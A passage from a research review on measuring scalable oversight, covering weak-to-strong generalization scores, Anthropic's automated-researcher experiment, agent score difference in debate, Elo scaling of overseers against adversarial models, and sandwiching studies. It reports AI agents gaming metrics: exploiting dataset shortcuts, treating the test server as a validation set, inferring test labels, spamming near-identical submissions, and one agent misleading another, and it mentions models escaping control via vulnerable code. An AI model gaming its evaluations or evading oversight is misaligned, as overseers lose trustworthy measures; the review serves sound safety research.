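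Researchers also choose what the floor and ceiling represent. *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains weak models on easy questions, has a combination of them label hard ones, and trains the strong student on those labels. The floor is weak models trained only on easy questions, while the ceiling is a strong model trained on correct answers to hard ones. The gap therefore reflects differences in training data as well as in the models. This setup is realistic if people can answer only the easy questions, but its PGR isn't comparable with one from Burns and colleagues, whose supervisor and student learn from two halves of the same dataset.

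### More recent scaling results

Later experiments haven't produced one scaling trend either. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* varied model sizes under its own training method and found larger gains when the weak and strong models were closer in size, for example with 7B models in both roles instead of a 1.5B supervisor and a 7B student. Gains were also larger for bigger students, for example in 3B-to-7B training compared with 1.5B-to-3B. If a laboratory keeps its supervisor and moves to a larger student, the student's size should therefore increase the gain, while the wider gap between the models should reduce it.

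*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) studied a related form of training during pretraining, in which students learned partly from a teacher model's predictions. All the models trained on 50 billion tokens. Smaller teachers generally helped larger students perform downstream tasks and predict unfamiliar kinds of text. They helped less on text like the training data, where the largest student, with 8 billion parameters, did worse with every smaller teacher. So the same supervision could look helpful or harmful depending on the test, much as the direction of the PGR trend in 2023 depended on the task.

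Theory allows both outcomes. According to Dong and colleagues, earlier work on linear models found limits on how much a weak teacher can improve the rate at which a student learns from more data. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that, in a simplified model of a neural network, a student can improve faster with scale than its teacher. If the teacher's error comes mainly from chance variation in its training data, this is always possible with a suitable choice of the student's size, amount of data and regularization. Under other conditions, the student may not improve faster than its teacher.

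Stopping training early may also change the trend. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) cites work on image networks in which stopping early improved the student when data were plentiful. Burns and colleagues found that students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first, then got worse within the first pass through the data. Using correct labels to choose the stopping point raised PGR on language tasks by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. A real supervisor wouldn't have those labels, and using the weak labels instead achieved only about a third of that improvement.

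## What did a near-perfect weak-to-strong score in 2026 show?

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents looked for better ways to train a strong model on weak labels. Their best method had a PGR of 0.97. Two researchers who spent seven days tuning methods from earlier papers had reached 0.23 with the same supervisor and the same student. A more capable student therefore can't explain the rise, but a high PGR can have causes other than good supervision.

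### How the agents searched

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 do the research. Each agent worked in its own sandbox and shared findings and code with the others. The agents proposed ideas, trained models and sent predictions for the test questions to a server, which returned a PGR. They had no direct access to the correct labels. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small open models. Wen and colleagues chose them because the gap between them was large, the supervisor did better than chance, and each training run took less than two hours.

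Each of the three tasks had two possible answers. In the first, a model picked the better of two chat replies. In the others, it judged whether a solution to a mathematics or programming problem was correct. Each task had an ordinary held-out test and an out-of-distribution test, whose questions were harder or came from a different source. Models trained on chat comparisons from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 were also tested on comparisons from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. The out-of-distribution mathematics problems came from AIME, a difficult American school competition, and the programming problems were harder ones from the same collection as the training data.

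The two researchers tuned four known methods as baselines: training the student on all the weak labels, training it on only the confident ones, an unsupervised method based on the student's zero-shot predictions, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. For a fifth baseline, they prompted the student without training it, using a prompt already optimised for Anthropic's own base models. Many PGR results lack a comparison with prompting alone. Most of the five baselines had a PGR of around 0.2.

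The agents worked on the chat task for five days, a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, but Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still reached almost three times the researchers' score. The comparison with people is uneven because the two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones.

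### How much came from the weak labels

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods. The five methods' PGRs range from 0.62 to 0.93, so the method that reached 0.97 is apparently not among them.

| Method | PGR | What the weak labels supply | What the student supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS + Evolution Strategy | 0.93 | The direction of a probe, and labels for one pass of training | The probe's signal, and a final stage that uses no labels |
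| EM Posterior | 0.78 | Evidence for revising the student's estimates | An initial estimate for every example |
| Overlap Density | 0.75 | All the training labels | A way to choose which half of the examples to use |
| MDL Curriculum | 0.68 | All the training labels, and the order of training | Nothing beyond what ordinary training uses |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Labels for a first round of training | New labels for the main round, softened where the student learned little |

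EM Posterior starts with the student's own preferences. Before any training, the student compares each pair of replies under several prompts and in both orders, which gives an initial probability that reply A is better. The method then estimates how reliable the supervisor is on examples of that kind, using clues such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the two models agree. Bayes' rule combines the two:

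odds that A is better = student's initial odds × P(weak label if A is better) / P(weak label if B is better)

Suppose the student gives A a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, but the supervisor favors B. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on such examples, the odds become 4 × 0.4/0.6, or about 2.7 to 1. The new training label still favors A, with a probability of 73%. It would favor B only if the supervisor were right more than 80% of the time. The student trains on these combined labels, and its new predictions help produce better labels for another round.

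The method that scored 0.93 uses the weak labels even more sparingly. It trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the student's internal states. This training uses no labels and finds a pattern that stays consistent when the two replies swap places. The probe can then sort replies into two groups but can't tell which group is better. For a given probe, the method uses the weak labels only to choose between the two groups, and it picks the answer that agrees with most of the labels.

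The method then trains the student for one pass on the weak labels, giving more weight to examples where the probe and supervisor agree. Next, without using any labels, it tries small random changes to the student's parameters and moves towards those that make the student's predictions more confident and less dependent on the order of the replies. Finally, it combines the predictions of 16 students trained this way.

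The two highest scores in the table belong to the methods that rely most on the student's own predictions. That fits the view that weak labels mostly identify the task while the student supplies the answers. But five methods are too few to establish a trend, and MDL Curriculum is evidence that the labels contained substantial information. It trains the student on the half of the examples that the supervisor labeled most confidently, then continues on the full set at a lower learning rate. Its PGR was still about three times the researchers' best. Wen and colleagues give no scores for these methods with scrambled weak labels, which would have shown how much the labels contributed.

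### Shortcuts and the test set

On mathematics and programming, the agents found ways to score well without using the supervisor's labels or the student's knowledge. Some exploited statistical patterns in the data that happened to correlate with correct answers. Others determined the answers independently. These methods get full credit under PGR because it depends only on how many predictions are correct.

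The team had tried to prevent this. For instance, it balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so that difficulty would not reveal whether a program was correct. None of the researchers foresaw the shortcuts the agents found, and when they patched the environment, the agents found others. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified the entries. Wen and colleagues ran the main search on chat preferences because that task was harder to exploit, and kept the other two tasks for testing whether methods transferred.

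Some of the shortcuts also worked on the out-of-distribution tests. Those tests changed the source or difficulty of the questions, but patterns created by how researchers build a dataset can remain after both changes. A good out-of-distribution score is therefore weaker evidence than it seems when the same team built both sets the same way.

The chat result has a different weakness. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and the server scored them on the test questions, including the out-of-distribution ones. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, this in effect turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. In one extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model from different random starting points, kept the one with the best test score and used it to train the next generation. Agents also inferred a few test labels from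 changes in the score. Submission limits suppressed such behavior only when they were as low as about ten over hundreds of hours.

Selection of this kind inflates scores even when nobody cheats. If PGR varied between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.04, the best of 100 runs would typically beat the average by about 0.10. An effect of that size could raise a score to 0.97 from 0.87, but not from 0.23. Repeated selection over several generations could add more. The best evidence that the improvement was real therefore comes from data not used in the search.

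### What happened on other tasks

Wen and colleagues took two of the agents' methods from the chat task and applied them to mathematics and programming. They allowed themselves to adjust settings such as the learning rate but not to add or remove parts of a method. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which was still about twice the best human-tuned result. The second had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on programming.

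The second method's failure on programs also helps explain its success on mathematics. It relied heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions, which were much weaker on programs, so its success depended heavily on the student's prior ability. Comparing the method's PGR across the two tasks would partly measure how much the student already knew about each.

Anthropic then tried one method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using chat helpfulness data and its production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. In its summary, Anthropic calls this method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the EM approach, which they list with a score of 0.78. So the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tried on the production system.

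Wen and colleagues blame the student's initial estimates. When they asked the production model to choose between two replies, its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. In the formula above, if the student's odds are close to 1 to 1, the combined label is just the supervisor's label, and the method becomes ordinary weak-to-strong training. The researchers suspect they elicited the preferences badly, because they asked for an immediate choice of A or B without letting the model reason first.

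The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results had vanished in production. That is true of the trial, but the trial tested only one method, with one simple way of reading the model's preferences. It doesn't support the claim that the method scales, nor does it establish that the method fails on large models in general.

### What remains after fixing the models

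Wen and colleagues' result came from the same models with the same ceiling, so the usual capability objection doesn't apply. The agents' methods brought out knowledge in the student that earlier methods had missed. The methods also transferred to mathematics, which makes it unlikely that the gain was all luck or overfitting.

But the search depended on information that a real supervisor of a superhuman model wouldn't have. Although the weak model supervised the student's training, the server calculated every PGR from the correct labels, so for 800 hours the agents could see which training methods worked. If nobody knew the answers, the agents would have no score to guide their search and no way to notice that a method had made performance worse, as one did on programming.

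Anthropic responds that agents can search for methods on tasks with known answers, then use those methods on tasks without them. It hopes, for example, to train agents this way to judge research plans, which have no answer key. This requires methods that transfer reliably to tasks nobody can grade. The evidence for such transfer is modest: two good results on mathematics, and one partial success and one failure on programming. The production trial adds no support.

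The agents' capability also affected the score. A more capable successor to Opus 4.6 would probably find better methods, and perhaps better shortcuts, for the same pair of Qwen models. PGR records could then rise every year even if the supervisor and student never changed. Researchers comparing these records would also have to hold the agents and the amount of searching fixed.

### Critiques and related experiments since April

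No independent group appears to have published a rerun of the search. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) reused the setting but prompted one agent to persuade another to pursue an unproductive direction. The two agents worked on weak-to-strong training with a shared forum and leaderboard. The second agent changed direction 21 percentage points more often as a result. Sharing findings helped Anthropic's agents, but this result suggests it could also let one bad agent mislead the rest.

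Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested the same kind of score more strictly. They trained students on weak labels for one set of human preferences and tested them on others, without using any examples from the new sets. Existing methods often looked successful on the original data but transferred poorly. In one case, where the ceiling was very close to the supervisor's score, PGR was 1,537.5% on the original data, but the transfer score on a second dataset was negative.

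Le and colleagues' remedy keeps the student's internal representations close to what they were before training. It transferred better overall, but not in every case. A Qwen student trained this way on HelpSteer3, one of the datasets in Anthropic's chat task, beat its supervisor by 0.33 points on the original data and by 4.69 on a second dataset, but scored 2.61 points below it on a third. These results show how much a method's measured success can depend on which preference data researchers choose for the test, but they don't refute the 0.97, because the methods and models differed from Anthropic's.

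Other automated research projects have had similar trouble with their scores. The post *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three runs by a team at Arcadia Impact, each with four to six Claude agents competing on a leaderboard. In one, the score rose steadily and the researcher thought all was well, but the logs showed that one agent had decided the metric was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical entries to exploit the noise. In the most successful run, the metric reached its maximum almost immediately, and the agents built harder tests. A commenter on the post had told Claude that its true goal was performance on a separate, hidden test set, but Claude's last 13 submissions were the same algorithm with different random seeds.

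In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) cite the Anthropic experiment as an early example of agents optimising alignment metrics. They argue that, at this stage, people still have to judge whether the agents have improved the property that matters or only the metric. They think this is hard to judge reliably, even when no agent is trying to sabotage the research, because the mistakes that survive optimisation are the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Anthropic reported the shortcuts it caught, but it can't tell from the PGR alone whether there were others.

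In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Anthropic moved on to failures that researchers can measure more directly, such as sycophancy.

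## Do scores that compare honest and deceptive models separate oversight from capability?

Judge accuracy and PGR both count correct answers, so a protocol gets credit for whatever the overseen model knew and was willing to say. Another approach is to run the protocol twice on each question, with the overseen model arguing for the true answer in one run and the false answer in the other, and compare how much the judge believed it each time. The same model argues both times, so its tendency to be right can't explain the difference. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues based the agent score difference (ASD) on this comparison and tested it in a small experiment.

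### How agent score difference works

After each run, the judge gives a probability that the answer the agent defended is correct. If T is that probability when the agent argues for the true answer, and F is the probability when it argues for the false one, then

ASD = log T − log F

In the paper's example, the judge gives the agent's answer a probability of 0.8 when the agent is honest and 0.6 when it is lying, so the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities needn't add up to one because they come from separate conversations. A positive ASD means that an agent trained to win the judge's agreement does better by telling the truth. If the ASD is zero, the agent gains nothing from honesty, and if it is negative, training would reward lying.

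The judge in this example favors the agent's answer both times, since both probabilities are above one half. If the experimenters assigned the wrong answer half the time, the judge's accuracy would be 50%, the same as tossing a coin. ASD still reflects the lower probability the judge gave to the lie, and training could use that difference.

A judge who believes everything scores zero, because T = F = 1 and log 1 − log 1 = 0. The formula doesn't include the share of questions the agent would answer correctly if left to itself, so this judge scores zero whether the agent is right 60% or 99% of the time. This removes the main objection to judge accuracy, which is that deferring to a usually correct model can look like good oversight. A judge who gives every argument a probability of 0.3 also scores zero, because uniform suspicion doesn't reward honesty either.

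In a simultaneous debate between two copies of a model, the judge reads the same transcript whichever copy counts as the agent, so F is 1 − T and ASD becomes the log-odds that the judge gives to the truth. For this kind of debate, ASD therefore provides roughly the same information as judge accuracy. It is more useful for one-sided protocols such as consultancy, because it requires no assumption about how often the consultant lies. Judge accuracy depends on that rate, which experimenters have to set themselves or leave to the model, and today's models mostly choose the truth.

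### What the experiment found

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues took 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a plausible wrong answer to each. GPT-4o-mini was the only judge. The five agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The calculator was meant to widen the gap between agent and judge.

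The published results use Brier scores instead of log scores, because a log score becomes infinite if a judge gives an answer a probability of zero. On the Brier scale, ASD runs from −2 to 2, and zero still means that honesty brings no advantage. The published figures can't be compared with the 0.29 in the example.

| Protocol | What the judge has to go on | ASD | Slope of ASD against agent score |
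|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | Two agents arguing for opposite answers | 1.366 to 1.423 | 0.7 to 2.0 |
| Judge alone | The question and the two answers | 1.235 | None |
| Single argument | One agent's case for its answer | 1.229 | 12.1 |
| Consultancy, four versions | One agent, which the judge can question | 0.283 to 0.367 | −7.2 to 6.8 |

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call the single-argument protocol "propaganda" and use it as a simple model of RLHF, in which a rater reads one response and scores it. It did no better than leaving the judge alone. Consultancy, which differs only in that the consultant also answers the judge's questions, did far worse. They conclude that this exchange makes the judge easier to manipulate, at least when the judge is GPT-4o-mini. Under consultancy, the accuracy scores for the judge's probabilities ranged from −0.545 to −0.629, worse than the −0.5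 a judge would get by answering 50% every time.

Debate had the highest ASD, but only slightly higher than the judge alone. For an unaided judge, and for simultaneous debate between copies of a model, the Brier version of ASD equals 4p − 2, where p is the average probability that the judge gives to the true answer. The table therefore implies that GPT-4o-mini gave the true answer a probability of about 81% without help and 85% or 86% after a simultaneous debate. If its probabilities varied between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points, an average over 100 questions would have a standard error of three points. Using the same questions for every protocol makes the comparison more precise, but four or five points is still a modest difference on a test this short. Debate beat consultancy by much more, mostly because consultancy made the judge do worse than it did alone.

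### Does honesty pay better as agents improve?

A high ASD with today's agents would be little comfort if it fell with stronger ones. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore also calculate an expected agent score, which they treat as a measure of the agent's capability:

expected agent score = q · log T + (1 − q) · log F

Here q is how often the agent argues for the truth. Most debate experiments assign sides at random, which corresponds to a q of one half. The paper instead assumes that agents respond to incentives, so q rises with ASD. With the settings used for the table, an agent argues for the truth about 80% of the time when ASD is 1.4 and about 57% of the time when it is 0.3. The slopes in the table show how ASD changes as this expected score rises. The paper reports a positive relationship for debate and for the single argument, and no significant trend for consultancy. It treats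 the debate result as a sign, but not a guarantee, that debate will keep rewarding honesty as models improve.

Five agents are too few to establish much about a slope. With five points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, and these five agents come from only three models. The consultancy results show how unstable such estimates are. The four versions of consultancy differ only in who speaks first and the number of turns, yet their slopes are −7.2, −1.7, 1.9 and 6.8. Letting the consultant speak first is unlikely to reverse the effect of its capability.

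The single argument had the steepest slope, 12.1, but didn't beat the unaided judge. ASD must lie between −2 and 2, so a slope of 12 can hold only across a range of agent scores about a third of a point wide. The agents must have been nearly equal by this measure, and extending the line to a much stronger agent would give an impossible ASD.

ASD and the expected agent score both come from the same judge's verdicts. This overlap matters most when a model debates a copy of itself, because a single probability per question then determines both. If the judge's probability for the truth rose from 80% to 85% on every question, ASD would rise from 1.2 to 1.4 and the expected agent score from about −0.36 to −0.32. The slope would be positive even if the agents were equally capable and one had been luckier with the judge.

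### What ASD leaves in

As the table shows, an unaided judge also has an ASD. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues explain that the agent then does best by agreeing with what the judge already believes, so the log version of ASD equals the judge's log-odds on the true answer. A judge who assigns 60% probability to the true answer scores 0.41, and one who assigns 90% scores 2.20. Replacing the first judge with the second therefore raises the score about fivefold, even though neither uses an oversight protocol.

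The score therefore still needs to be corrected for the overseer's capability. The easiest correction is to subtract the ASD of the same judge working alone. In the experiment, this leaves debate with 0.13 to 0.19, the single argument with about −0.01, and consultancy with −0.87 to −0.95, so debate is the only protocol in the table that improved on the judge alone.

For debates between copies of a model, the subtraction on the log scale gives the log of the factor by which the transcript changed the judge's odds. A judge who moves from 80% to 90% goes from 4-to-1 odds to 9-to-1 odds, a factor of 2.25. A judge who starts at 95% and moves by the same factor ends at 97.7%. Both judges received equally strong evidence, but the second gained only 2.7 points of probability. The Brier version would therefore make the debate look less useful to the better judge, who already scores 1.8 out of 2 without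 the debate.

The log version has its own weakness, because it depends only on the ratio of T to F. A judge that assigns 8% probability to true arguments and 6% to false ones has the same ASD as one that assigns 80% and 60%, even though the first judge gives little credence to either. The Brier version scores the first judge much lower than the second. So two teams could rank the same protocols differently because they chose different scoring rules.

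Subtracting the unaided score removes the effect of what the judge already knew, but not of its skill at following an argument, which also improves with general capability. The agent's capability also affects the score, because a more capable agent may explain the truth more clearly, which raises T, or lie more convincingly, which raises F. ASD measures the net effect for one pair of models. Five agents and one judge are too few to show how that effect changes with capability.

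### When the liar is only following instructions

To calculate ASD, experimenters must tell the agent which answer to defend. They prompt it to argue as well as it can, whether or not it believes the answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues stress that their results, like those of earlier debate experiments, assume that current models can imitate honest and dishonest behavior reasonably well.

ASD may depend partly on how willing a model is to lie when told to. When Carro and colleagues assigned their debaters opposite statements, they worried that models trained to be truthful would exploit loose wording and end up defending much the same position, so they required each debater to keep to a line of reasoning that fitted its side. A model that drifts back toward the truth when told to lie is easier to beat than one with its own reasons for lying, so ASD would come out too high. Willingness to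 follow such instructions may also vary between models. Engels and colleagues, for example, had to leave Claude 3.5 Haiku out of one of their adversarial games because it often refused to play. A change in ASD from one model generation to the next could therefore reflect a change in willingness rather than in persuasiveness.

An average can also hide the cases that matter most. If ASD were 1.5 on 95 questions and −1 on the other five, the average would be 1.375, about what debate scored in the experiment. An agent that could recognise those five questions would still score higher by lying on them. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work should look at the worst ASDs a protocol produces, because a single piece of vulnerable code that gets past the overseer might let a model copy itself out of its developer's control.

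Researchers can avoid role-play by using mistakes that a model makes by itself. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the strong model defended its own solutions, some of which were wrong, so researchers can compare how the judge treats right and wrong solutions without telling any model to lie. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges accepted 7.3 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions under debate than under consultancy, and rejected about as many right ones. A judge that accepted everything would again score zero on this comparison. Elasky and colleagues consider wrongly accepted solutions the more harmful error in training, because they teach a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas a wrongly rejected solution only withholds a reward. But these were honest mistakes, and a model that knew where its solution failed could steer the judge away from the flaw.

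Carro and colleagues made a similar comparison between judges, using panels that discussed a debate before deciding, and looked at members who were outnumbered. In panels of similar judges, lone members gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, even when those with the right answer had been more confident. In mixed panels, the pattern reversed. Wrong answers can therefore have the advantage even when nobody is trying to deceive, and whether they do can depend on who is on the panel.

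ASD has not replaced accuracy as a metric. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) compares debate with market making, a protocol in which successive arguments move a probability until it settles, and reports that market making was up to 8% more accurate. These accuracy figures don't show which protocol gives honesty the larger advantage. Because market making produces a probability for each answer, the researchers could have measured this with one more run per question.

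### Ratings for overseers and their opponents

Engels and colleagues also set honest overseers against models that try to defeat them, but they measure capability separately from the contest. They use Elo ratings, which turn a difference in rating into a probability of winning:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A player rated 100 points lower wins about 36% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9%.

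Each model in the study has a General Elo, its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. It also has two Domain Elos for every oversight game, one for playing the overseer (called Guard) and one for playing the opponent (called Houdini). Fourteen models played one another in both roles, and their Domain Elos are the ratings that best fit how often each overseer beat each opponent. Plotting Domain Elo against General Elo shows how much a generally better model gains in each role.

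Engels and colleagues expect a model's skill at a game to depend on its general ability in up to three stages. Skill stays flat while the model is too weak to play at all, rises linearly with general ability after that, and flattens again once the model plays as well as the game allows. They tested this pattern on a counting game with a known winning strategy, for which models wrote programs to play on their behalf. Ratings followed the expected pattern, with some deviations among weaker models. For the oversight games, they included a flat stage only where the data justified the extra complexity.

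On the rising parts, the two slopes determine what happens as models improve. Let m be the overseer's slope, k the opponent's slope, g the overseer's General Elo and G the opponent's lead in General Elo. Apart from a constant that reflects which side the game favors, the overseer's advantage in Domain Elo is

(m − k) · g − k · G

If the opponent improves while the overseer stays the same, the gap G grows, and the overseer loses k points of advantage for every point of that growth. With k at 0.5, a 400-point increase in G reduces the overseer's advantage by 200 points, which lowers a 50% win rate to 24%. The overseer's own slope has no effect on this loss. If k is zero, a stronger opponent is no harder to oversee.

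The overseer's slope matters when both models improve together and the gap between them stays constant. With m at 1 and k at 0.5, a 400-point improvement on both sides gives the overseer a net gain of 200 points over its opponent, which raises its chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 76%. With the slopes swapped, the same improvement would lower its chance to 24%. The authors therefore want games with a steep slope for overseers and a shallow one for opponents.

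### What the debate ratings show

For debate, the judge played the overseer and the debaters played its opponent. The questions included 20 each from TruthfulQA, BoolQ, QuALITY and PrOntoQA. The two debaters argued for opposite assigned answers, taking turns for three rounds, and the judge then picked a side. When a question came with an article, the judge could not read the article.

On TruthfulQA, judges' ratings rose with General Elo, while debaters' ratings stayed flat. The researchers found similar patterns on QuALITY and PrOntoQA, but on BoolQ both ratings were mostly flat. They call the main result promising because it suggests that a good judge could remain effective against extremely persuasive debaters.

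The flat line for debaters is weaker evidence than it seems. One of the two debaters always defends the truth, so a stronger model improves both sides of the debate, and Engels and colleagues say a flat line is expected because the format is adversarial. This suggests that the extra strength on the two sides roughly cancels out. It doesn't show that a judge could resist a strong liar if no equally strong debater were defending the truth. Engels and colleagues also acknowledge that advanced debaters might collude against the judge.

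The rising line for judges has a different problem, because there is no line for the same judges working without a debate. Ren and colleagues found that when models answer TruthfulQA questions alone, their accuracy closely follows general capability. Judges that ignored the transcript and relied on their own knowledge would therefore also have produced a rising line. The data can't rule out that the slope entirely reflects what better models know. The small number of questions adds to the uncertainty, since pairing every judge with every debater produces many debates about the same 20 questions.

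The paper's best-known figures come from applying these lines to a plan for supervising much stronger systems in stages. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. For a target 400 points above the first overseer, the estimated chance that every stage succeeds is 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames.

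Debate's rate of 51.7% is the highest of the four protocols, as Elasky and colleagues note. But a judge who guesses wins half of all debates, whereas random play almost never wins the other games, as Engels and colleagues point out. Intermediate stages would hardly help in debate, because the line for debaters is flat, so a weaker debater is no easier to judge than a stronger one. The 51.7% is therefore close to what guessing would achieve in a single debate, and it doesn't show that debate is the safest of the four protocols.

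All four estimates also extrapolate beyond the data. The models' General Elos ran from 1103 to 1377, so no overseer faced an opponent more than 274 points above it. The estimates for a gap of 400 assume that the fitted lines stay straight beyond that range. Oversight could be easier than the lines imply if opponents' skill levelled off, or harder if overseers' skill levelled off first.

### How close this comes to a capability-correlation test

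This is the closest published equivalent to Ren and colleagues' test for scores that depend on two models. It measures capability outside the oversight game, varies the overseer and the opponent separately, and covers far more model pairs than any debate experiment described earlier. Its slopes are also more useful than correlations because they estimate how many points of skill a given improvement in general capability adds.

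The two approaches would nevertheless judge the same result in opposite ways. A steep line for overseers means that oversight skill closely follows general capability. Ren and colleagues would count this against a metric, but Engels and colleagues recommend games with this property because overseers will then improve as models become more capable. Both judgments are reasonable for their own purposes. Someone predicting whether oversight will keep up wants a steep line, while someone deciding which research to fund wants to know what the protocol contributed to it. Answering the second question requires also rating each judge without the protocol and comparing the two lines.

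General Elo is also a worse measure than the capabilities score, because it depends on which answers people like. Engels and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the deviations in their counting game. Like Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, they used prompting to produce the opponents' behavior. They would have preferred to train models to be adversarial, but many of the models were proprietary and couldn't be trained this way.

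Nobody seems to have repeated the full set of contests with newer models as of October 2026, but some of the year's experiments bear on its predictions. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings, two of which had wide gaps between the model and its judge on abstract grid puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles and its judge 12.5%, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 60.5% and its judge 28.8%. Debate improved on consultancy by 14.0 and 15.7 points in these pairings. Debate gave no benefit when Qwen3.5-35B was paired with a judge 13 points behind it on programming problems. So a wide gap in general ability doesn't stop debate from helping. This is consistent with the declining success rates, because a protocol can help a judge more even as the judge's overall performance gets worse.

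*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* gives an example of a protocol making up for a weaker overseer. When the researchers weakened the judge and let the solver reply to its critic, the solver ended training almost as accurate as with the standard judge and no reply. In Elo terms, the extra round raised the judge's skill at the game without raising its general ability. A plot of Domain Elo against General Elo with one line for each version of the protocol could show this effect clearly.

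Human overseers are harder to include because Chatbot Arena rates only models. Carro and colleagues used leaderboards to check that their debater outranked every AI judge, but for human judges they could only recruit non-experts and assume a large gap between them and the debater. Debate made the human judges more accurate but had mixed effects on the AI judges, so a line fitted to models may not predict well how people would do.

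## Do critiques and AI assistance improve oversight beyond what better models bring?

In most research on AI assistance, the overseers are people. A model helps them check an answer, either through conversation or by writing a critique of the answer's flaws. As in debate experiments, a strict test compares their accuracy with this help to the accuracy they would get by adopting the model's own answer or verdict.

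### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed the sandwiching design in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) was the first to test it. In this design, non-experts work with a more capable model, without expert help, until they are confident in the results. Experts who know more than the model then grade those results. Bowman and colleagues simplified this by using answer keys instead of experts and letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it.

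Participants answered 100 four-choice questions with the help of a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant. One group of five worked on MMLU. Another group of five worked on QuALITY, with five minutes for each question about a story of about 5,000 words. The researchers dropped one person from each group for beating the best model result without help.

| Who answers | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
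| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 reasoning attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four assisted people, votes pooled | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Assisted people beat even the model's best result alone by about ten points on both tasks. With 100 questions, each assisted average has a standard error of perhaps two to four points, so the lead is probably real. Comparing assisted people with the model alone separates assistance from deference. Comparing them with unassisted people doesn't, because copying the model would also have raised scores on QuALITY.

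However, people can beat the model without catching any of its mistakes. Suppose that participants either knew an answer or guessed at random. Their score of 57.2% on MMLU's four-choice questions then implies that they knew about 43% of the answers. If they answered those themselves and copied the model on the rest, where it was right 57.2% of the time, they would have scored 75.6%, which is 0.2 points above their actual score. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72.0%, about five points below the actual score. Both estimates depend on people recognising what they know and on the model doing equally well on the questions they don't know. The second assumption is optimistic, because questions that are hard for people are often hard for models too.

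Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suspected the same strategy. On MMLU, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly, though harder questions may have led to longer conversations. The strategy depends on people knowing things that the model doesn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

Researchers still use this design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a user guides a model as it writes the requirements for software that the user can't fully specify or check. An expert then evaluates the requirements document. Copying the model is a weak baseline here because the user knows things about the goal that the model doesn't. The document could improve because the user communicates the goal better, even if the user is no better at spotting the model's mistakes.

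### Three abilities of one model

A flaw is often easier to confirm than to find, so critiques could help people who can't judge a whole answer alone. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. People looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with up to eight critiques from the model. When a summary had been written to mislead, people found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% of the time without them. The writers of these summaries considered about the same share of people's own critiques valid with help (71%) as without (73%).

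People who accepted the summaries as written would have caught none of these flaws. But the experiment can't show whether people did better than they would have by copying the model's critiques, because it didn't measure how many of the flaws those critiques covered on their own, and people edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted.

Larger models criticised their own summaries more helpfully, even though the flaws in those summaries were harder to find. General capability could explain this, so Saunders and colleagues also compared three abilities within each model. They measured all three by the quality of the answer that results:

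- Generation (G) is the average quality of a single answer.
- Discrimination (D) is the quality of the better of two answers, as chosen by the model's own estimate of whether each is flawed.
- Critique (C) is the quality of the better of two answers, as chosen by a person who checks the model's critique of each and judges how serious the flaw is.

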